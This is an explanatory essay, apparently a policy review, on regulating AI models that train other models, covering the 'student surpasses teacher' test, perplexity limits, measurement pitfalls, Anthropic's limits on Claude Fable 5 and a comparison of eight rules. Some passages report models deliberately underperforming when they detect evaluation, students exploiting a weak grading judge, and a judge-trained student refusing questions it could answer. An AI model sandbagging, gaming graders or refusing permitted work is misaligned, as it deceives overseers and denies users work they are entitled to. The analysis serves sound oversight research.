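Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that do things people did not intend. Such a limit might also leave a lot of progress unaffected. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open models whose base versions had the same perplexity, and found that their scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models. If closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov, who wrote the paper, calls far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

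Models from different companies are also harder to compare because they may split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total penalty of 1.5 for predicting the same word. If one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it into two, their penalties per token are 1.5 and 0.75, so the second looks twice as good even though both predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared set of texts for the comparison.

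Despite their criticisms, Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of rules. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so progress would jump if someone lifted or broke the limit.

### Different results from the same models

Even with an agreed set of tests, the ranking of student and teacher can reverse without any change to either model. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computing power it may use to answer. Much of their data comes from outside sources that did not test every model in the same way.

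Whether a student appears to surpass its teacher can depend on how many attempts each model gets. DeepSeek's distilled student with 7 billion weights was far behind its teacher on the AIME maths contest when each had one attempt per problem, but the student's most common answer from 64 attempts beat the teacher's single attempt. Even when both models get the same number of attempts, which one scores higher can depend on that number, as the research on pass@k found.

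Thinking time has less predictable effects. OpenAI's o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, scores only 0.45 points more than o3 on the Epoch index, well within the margin of error. But according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggested in December that some models make better use of extra output than others, which might explain why OpenAI's perplexity figures show a sudden acceleration and capability indexes do not. If they are right, a student could lead its teacher when both answer briefly and fall behind when both think at length.

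Tools and prompts matter enough that *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes separate forecasts for models with basic set-ups and models with carefully optimised ones. A prompt alone can have a large effect, as the choice of grading instruction did in the self-rewarding experiments with Llama 2.

Companies usually want a new model to score as highly as possible, but under the surpassing test they would have a reason to give the teacher the best tools and the most thinking time, and to test the student with a plain prompt. A regulator could require the best known set-up for each model within the same computing budget, but it would depend on the company or on expert evaluators to find that set-up.

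Memorised questions can also reverse which model scores higher. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 100 of them were in the student's training data. The student gets all of those right and 70% of the others, so it scores 73%. Its teacher, which has seen none of the questions, scores 72%. On the 900 questions that neither model had seen, the teacher would probably be two points ahead. This problem is harder to detect when another model trains the student, because a teacher that has seen the test questions may include reworded versions of them in the student's synthetic data. The safest remedy is to test both models on new questions written after their training has ended.

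Old tests can also leave a student almost no room to show that it is better than a good teacher. About 6.5% of the questions in the knowledge test MMLU contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-4.1 had already reached 90.2% in 2025.

Then there is chance. If the programming scores of 80 and 82 came from separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

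√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 500) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points, which is more than the student's lead. Each model would have to answer about 3,000 questions before a lead of two points met the usual 95% standard. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one usually reduces the number. Tests of dangerous skills tend to be much shorter, because the tasks take so long to write. With 40 hacking tasks, even the student's 20-point lead would fall just short of the standard.

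The problem gets worse if a rule covers many skills. Suppose a student exactly matches its teacher at 20 dangerous skills, and the test for each skill has a 5% chance of wrongly showing the student ahead. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will do so.

Some measurement errors matter less when comparing two models than when checking one model against a fixed limit. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change these horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of two hours might really be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error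 of this kind affects all the models. It should also have less effect on a comparison between a student and teacher tested on the same tasks.

Finally, a student might do badly on purpose, either because its developer trained it to or because it detects that it is being tested. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations. Poor results can hide ability. The student trained by the overly strict judge was still able to name most of the capitals it refused to give. The judge caused this by accident, but a company could produce a similar effect deliberately.

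Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could briefly train a model to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. This training could also teach the student new abilities, so a higher score afterwards might reflect either hidden abilities or new ones. Giving the teacher the same training would help auditors tell which, since a much larger gain in the student's score would suggest that its developer had hidden abilities.

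### Before, during or after training

Nobody can test a student model before it exists. If a ban depends on the result of training, a company may learn that it has broken the law only once it has the forbidden model, which someone could then use or steal.

Tests during training would give some warning, but they could easily understate the student's final capabilities. A base model that is behind its teacher halfway through pre-training still has to finish pre-training and then go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The comparison of GPT-4o and o1 shows how much can change without any improvement in the base model.

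The alternative is to predict the result. Developers train a series of small models, measure how the loss falls as they add computing power, and extend the curve to the model they plan to build. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A regulator without access to such experiments would have to rely on past trends, and these can change suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Over nine months, the old trend would give a fall of less than 0.02, while the new rate gives almost 0.12. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

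Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss would not show what the model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

Forecasts of capability scores have been better, but not precise. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress because of that timing. They forecast that in October 2028 the best models will complete tasks that take people 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Trends also differ between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the speed of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 but not until late 2025 at Anthropic, so a forecast for one company based on the other's record would have been wrong.

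Student models' abilities are especially hard to predict. When Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with training compute, they left out distilled models because a teacher's contribution could distort the relationship. A regulator who used their curve to predict a student's ability would therefore be applying it to a kind of model the study excluded. Other methods don't account for the teacher at all. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, use a model's release date to predict how highly people will rate it, then use that predicted rating to predict its test scores. This may work for tracking the best models over time, but it would give the same prediction for every student released on the same day.

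The closer two models are in capability, the more accurate a prediction of which is better has to be. DeepSeek could have been confident, before any training, that a student with 1.5 billion weights would not match R1. A company that plans a successor many times larger than its teacher can be nearly as confident that the successor will surpass it. A regulator could accept predictions in such cases and require a company to seek permission whenever the two models' predicted scores were within, say, three points on the Epoch index. But the best score on that index rose by 8.55 points in the seven months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, so three points equals more than two months of progress at the frontier, and many of the successors that companies build would fall within that margin.

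## Should the rules depend on whether the student surpasses the teacher?

Even if regulators could measure perfectly whether a student model surpasses its teacher, they would still have to decide whether to ban training on that basis. Such a ban would allow a lot of ordinary work. But companies could get around it fairly easily, and it would permit some training that seems more dangerous than the training it forbids.

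### The nearest published rules

No government, company or research group seems to have published the surpassing test as a rule about models that train models. Most definitions of recursive self-improvement depend instead on how much people are involved. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, describes it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing use of AI in AI research, and "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation, when the process needs no human intervention. Under this definition, none of the four practices counts as recursive self-improvement as long as people choose the teachers and judge the results.

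Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that true recursive self-improvement requires a system to understand its own workings and modify itself directly, for example by enlarging its working memory. Under this stricter condition, a model that trains a successor doesn't qualify.

Some definitions compare an AI system with an earlier one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a system that improves its own architecture, training or code enough to become "meaningfully more capable", then uses the improved version to make further improvements. A tutoring model that outperformed its teacher would meet only roughly the first half of this definition, unless it then improved other models.

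The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, began an initiative on managing the risks from recursive self-improvement in August 2026, with an initial grant of $875,000 and the Future of Life Institute as its partner. Its announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), acknowledges that there is no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. Jackson, the researcher in charge, has since started a series on the problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

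The closest rule already in use is Anthropic's own. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company must publish a risk analysis of any new model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. But the rule applies whether or not any of the older models taught the new one, and it does not ban the new model.

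The Beijing scientists' red line also comes close, since it covers new systems of "similar or greater abilities", but it exempts anything that people approve and assist.

One can build the surpassing test from these statements. Training by a model counts as AI improving AI if

C(student) > C(teacher) + m

where C is an agreed measure of capability and m is a margin that allows for chance. If the teacher scores 150 and the margin is 2, a student that scores 151 does not count and one that scores 153 does.

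### The case for the test

The test addresses the fear behind the bans, because a runaway process requires each generation to be better than the last. If every student keeps 95% of its teacher's ability, the tenth student in a chain has about 60% of the first teacher's ability. If every student is 5% better than its teacher, the tenth is about 63% better than the first teacher. A ban based on the test would stop the second chain but allow the first, along with most compression distillation.

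The surpassing test would also apply in the same way whether the teacher wrote examples, gave grades or used a method not yet invented. New York's distillation clause, by contrast, covered "supervised learning" and so probably didn't cover reinforcement learning with a judge.

Oversight is another reason to make the rules depend on whether the student surpasses the teacher. Lermen warns that new models could learn to cheat in training environments designed by less capable models of the previous generation. A teacher that is more capable than its student has a reasonable chance of noticing the cheating. The students that exploited GPT-4o-mini's grading show what can happen when a judge is too weak.

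### Ways around the test

The best-known weakness of rules that depend on whether the student surpasses the teacher is that nobody can be sure of this until the student exists. A regulator could then order the company to delete the student, but the staff would still know how to make another.

Another problem with the margin is that small improvements can add up. If the margin is 2 points and each generation improves by 1.9, ten generations gain 19 points without any of them counting as surpassing its teacher. A margin of zero would prevent this but would penalize companies for random variation in test scores.

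Most students also have several teachers, so the rule has to specify which ones the student must beat. Suppose a company's own model, which scores 150, writes 99% of a student's training text. A competitor's model, which scores 157, writes the other 1%, and the student scores 154. If the ban applies only when a student beats all its teachers, the company escapes it by buying a little text from its competitor. If beating any one teacher is enough, the ban would cover almost every new model, because even a small classifier that filtered web pages counts as a teacher.

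Weighting the teachers by how much text they wrote gives an average of 150.07, so this student would count. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because a judge can affect a student without writing any of it. Twelve verdicts from an overly strict judge were enough to make one student refuse questions it could answer.

The developer of the world's best model can't name a stronger model as the teacher, which limits this loophole where it would matter most. But the developer could still argue that the teacher was its model combined with a search program, or its model given thousands of attempts at each problem. Each version of AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, was weaker than the combination of network and search it learned from.

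A company can also divide the training into stages. It could distil a model that scores 150 into a student that scores 149, then use reinforcement learning with human-written unit tests to raise the student to 155. The student wouldn't surpass its teacher in the first stage and would have no teacher in the second. Companies wouldn't need to change much, since reinforcement learning often follows distillation.

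Comparing the finished student with every model that helped at any stage would fix this, but the rule would then also count students whose teachers contributed little, such as a large model that would have surpassed its much smaller teacher without any distillation. To find out what a teacher contributed, a developer would have to train a second student without it, which could nearly double the cost of a frontier model.

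The most serious objection to such a rule is that whether a student surpasses its teacher has little to do with how dangerous it is. The rule would cover the 1.7-billion-weight student that narrowly beat its teacher at maths, although both models were weak. If a model was very good at hacking, a slightly worse copy of it would be exempt, even if the copy had none of the original's safeguards and anyone could download it.

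AI can also improve another AI without teaching it. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, transcribed part of Anthropic's November presentation to investors. According to the company, Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. Similar work used to take dozens of engineers months.

The presentation also describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let developers train models with less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, Anthropic could train the same model with 25 units of computing instead of 100, or use all 100 to train a better one. The company expects Claude eventually to find such multipliers entirely on its own. If Claude found one and Anthropic used it to train the same model with a quarter of the computing, AI development would become much faster even though no student had surpassed its teacher.

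### Anthropic's limits on Fable 5

A rule could instead depend on what the training is for. Anthropic introduced such a restriction when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Classifiers screen for requests that would help with frontier AI development, such as building pre-training pipelines or designing AI chips, and a separate classifier screens for distillation attempts.

In the system card, Anthropic says it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies most willing to break those terms would have gained the most.

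At first, Anthropic planned to limit the model's help with frontier development without telling the user. The original system card, which Willison quotes, listed methods such as changing the user's prompt or fine-tuning the model. In it, Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The secret limits drew fierce criticism, much of which Goldman (2026) collected in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert, who works on open models, called them "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought they strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress.

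Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible within days. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it had originally hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, and making one robust enough takes time. It added that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and so block fewer harmless requests. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

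Not everyone objected to the restriction itself. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, calls Anthropic's reasons for not wanting others to develop frontier models with Fable "fully legitimate".

A rule based on purpose avoids the timing problem because it applies when someone asks for help, rather than when a finished model turns out to be too good. But people can easily hide their purpose. A request for a hundred thousand maths problems looks the same whether the problems are for a school tutor or the next frontier model.

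The restriction also applies only to projects outside Anthropic. Anthropic trained Fable 5 partly on synthetic data from other models and continued to use Fable 5 in its own research. This is unsurprising if the restriction is meant to protect the company's technology, but as a way to slow AI development, it leaves out the developer with the most capable model.

### Howard's suggestion

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed almost the opposite the day after the release. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, he suggested that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work but let all others use it. In his view, the frontier would then stop moving by definition. He also thought the plan would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power that Anthropic's policy would worsen.

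Howard said he did not want to slow down self-improving AI and would rather open it up to as many people as possible. He argued that a company that has the best model and calls for a slowdown should start by making sure it can't use that model itself.

The suggestion has an advantage over the surpassing test because a regulator would only have to rank existing models, rather than predict how good a student will be. But the frontier could still advance. Suppose the leading lab's model scores 156 and the second lab's scores 150. The second lab uses the leader's model to train one that scores 158. The best score has risen by 2 points, and the first lab would then be allowed to use that model to retake the lead.

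The leading lab could also continue with its second-best model, since older and weaker models have been good enough for a lot of filtering and rewriting. The rule might still slow the leader and bring the others closer, but whether that would slow the frontier depends on how much the others gain from access. The rule would also need a ranking that includes unreleased models, since a lab could otherwise avoid being ranked first by keeping its best model private.

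Another version would apply Howard's standard to the student, so that the rule covers training by a model only if the new model is better than any existing one. A company could no longer avoid the rule by naming a stronger teacher or by splitting the training into stages. A weak student that surpasses a weak teacher would be exempt, because better models already exist.

Nearly every frontier model now learns from earlier models in some way, so a ban on AI-trained models that beat the best existing model would block almost any progress at the frontier. It would work much like a cap on capability at today's highest score, and it would still allow dangerous copies of existing models.

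Anthropic already compares new models with its own most capable model in its risk assessments. It did not have to assess separately whether Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could automate research, because the more capable Mythos Preview had already fallen below the threshold. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview, so the company assessed it directly. This approach saves work, but it assumes that a model that is less capable overall is not much better than the stronger model at automating research.

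### A fixed limit on capability

A fixed capability limit would apply equally to a dangerous copy and a dangerous original, regardless of who taught them. The difficulty is choosing the limit and showing that a model has reached it.

Anthropic has a threshold for models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, excellent research teams. In June it concluded that Mythos 5 was below this threshold, partly because the model could not replace the company's researchers and AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. In the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still judged the model to be well below the company's researchers.

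The result of the pace test depends heavily on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November report that Anthropic commissioned from METR. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance caused 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8, just short of the doubling that the test requires. If AI had caused all of the acceleration, the pace would have reached the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

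Companies also write their own scales. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), a newsletter, reported OpenAI's first "High" rating for self-improvement in November. That rating and Anthropic's threshold may not mark the same level of ability, so a law would need a common standard.

A fixed limit would also permit any amount of self-improvement below it. A company could run a fast automated loop until its model reached the limit, and might not notice in time that the model had passed it.

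### The source of the training signal

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. According to a technical paper Salvaggio cites, anyone who builds a self-improvement loop is claiming that some signal can stand in for a person's judgment. This idea could support two very different rules.

One rule would count training only when the signal comes from a model's outputs or evaluations. It would exempt outside checks such as proof checkers, and so would allow some of the most effective training. The other rule would count any automatic signal that replaces a person's judgment, including a proof checker used in place of a mathematician. It would cover a large share of ordinary machine learning, since programs have long used automatic scores.

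Salvaggio gives a possible reason to worry less about training with outside checks. Models have improved quickly at tasks with checkable answers, especially code and maths, but research also requires choosing good questions and recognising when an approach has failed. In a summer 2026 study, AI agents tried to answer research questions from papers they had not seen. They could do the engineering but did not adjust when their approach was clearly failing. This is some evidence that progress on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to all of research. It is weaker evidence that such progress is safe, because AI labs spend much of their time on the engineering that the agents could do.

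### Reporting without prohibition

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) accept in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that the risk is serious enough to prepare for, but do not accept that it already justifies a slowdown. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would start by collecting information.

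Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how much distillation, better data and other factors contribute to their models' progress. Companies would also disclose what data they train on, how much computing they use to generate synthetic data, and how often people review work they have given to AI. Fist and colleagues would not legally require these disclosures, and would limit legal duties to subjects such as risk management and incidents.

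Voluntary reports may not be enough. Developers of the leading closed models reveal almost nothing about how much of their training text came from models, and a company has little reason to publish a figure that might lead to regulation. But good reports would help with almost every other rule. For example, a regulator cannot tell whether a teacher model mattered without some account of what it contributed.

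Fist and colleagues also recommend agreeing in advance on thresholds for severe risk. If AI research crossed one, the government and companies would consider moving staff and computing power from automated AI research to making AI safer or spreading existing abilities more widely. Compression distillation could help with the second, since it makes existing abilities cheaper.

Fist and colleagues offer their sample thresholds as illustrations, not proposals. One resembles the surpassing test, and would measure how much models improve from one version to the next over a given time. A gain of three points in a month might cross this threshold when the same gain over a year would not. The surpassing test treats both gains alike. Other thresholds are absolute, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.

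They also list five criteria for policies. One is that a policy should barely slow the spread of existing AI, and the surpassing test does well on it. Another is that a policy should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. The test does badly on that one because it would forbid an AI school tutor that was better at maths than last year's model.

### Eight rules and six cases

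Suppose a lab owns the world's best model, which scores 150 on a capability index. Last year's model scores 140. The lab has six projects:

- **Compressed model:** The best model teaches a smaller one, which reaches 146.
- **Student that beats its teacher:** A small model that scores 60 teaches an even smaller one through on-policy distillation, and the student reaches 65.
- **Expert iteration:** The best model trains on its own proofs after a proof checker has accepted them, and reaches 153.
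- **AI preference labels:** Last year's model labels replies to make a new model more polite. The new model scores 149 both before and after this training.
- **Filtered data:** Last year's model selects web pages for a larger new model, which reaches 154.
- **Iterated amplification:** A person and copies of a small model train its successors for safety research. The score rises from 50 to 55 in each of the first few rounds' best cases, and stays far below the best model's.

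In the table, "yes" means the project counts as AI improving AI, or the rule would forbid it. The fixed limit is 145, which the best model had already passed when the rule began.

| Rule | Compressed model | Student that beats its teacher | Expert iteration | AI preference labels | Filtered data | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student surpasses teacher | No | Yes | Yes, if the teacher is the previous version | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the teacher is the previous model |
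| Student surpasses the best existing model | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Howard's suggestion | Probably not | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fixed limit of 145 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signal comes from a model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes, once a model replaces the person |
| Purpose is to advance the frontier | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| No human intervention | No | No | No | No | No | No |
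| Reporting only | Report | Report | Report | Report | Report | Report |

The compressed model counts under the fixed limit because it is still very capable, and under the signal rule because it learned from another model's text. The rules that depend on progress do not cover it. Someone who fears misuse would therefore want a different rule from someone who fears a runaway process.

The rules split differently on expert iteration. Most count it as self-improvement because it raises the best score in the world, but the signal rule exempts it because the verdicts came from a proof checker. An exemption for outside checks would permit the kind of progress that the best-model yardstick is meant to detect.

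The preference labels added nothing to the new model's score, and they count under the surpassing test only because that model was already better than last year's. The test compares two models' abilities, so it cannot distinguish a teacher that caused an improvement from one that did not contribute to it.

Filtered data shows the gap in Howard's suggestion, because the lab moved the frontier from 150 to 154 without ever using its top model. It is unclear how the signal rule applies here, since people wrote the pages and a model chose them.

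A ban on training students that surpass their teachers would cover iterated amplification, even though its models are weak and its purpose is safety. Comparing the student with the best existing model instead would allow the project without a special exemption, at least until its models approached the frontier.

The row for human intervention is all "no" because people started and directed every project. A ban using the AI Security Institute's definition would let the lab continue all six, including the two that produced the most capable models in the world.

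The best-model yardstick and the purpose rule give nearly the same answers, but only because each project achieved what the lab intended. Expert iteration would still count under the purpose rule if it had left the best model at 150, but it would not count under the yardstick. If the compressed model had unexpectedly reached 151, compression would count under the yardstick but not under the purpose rule.
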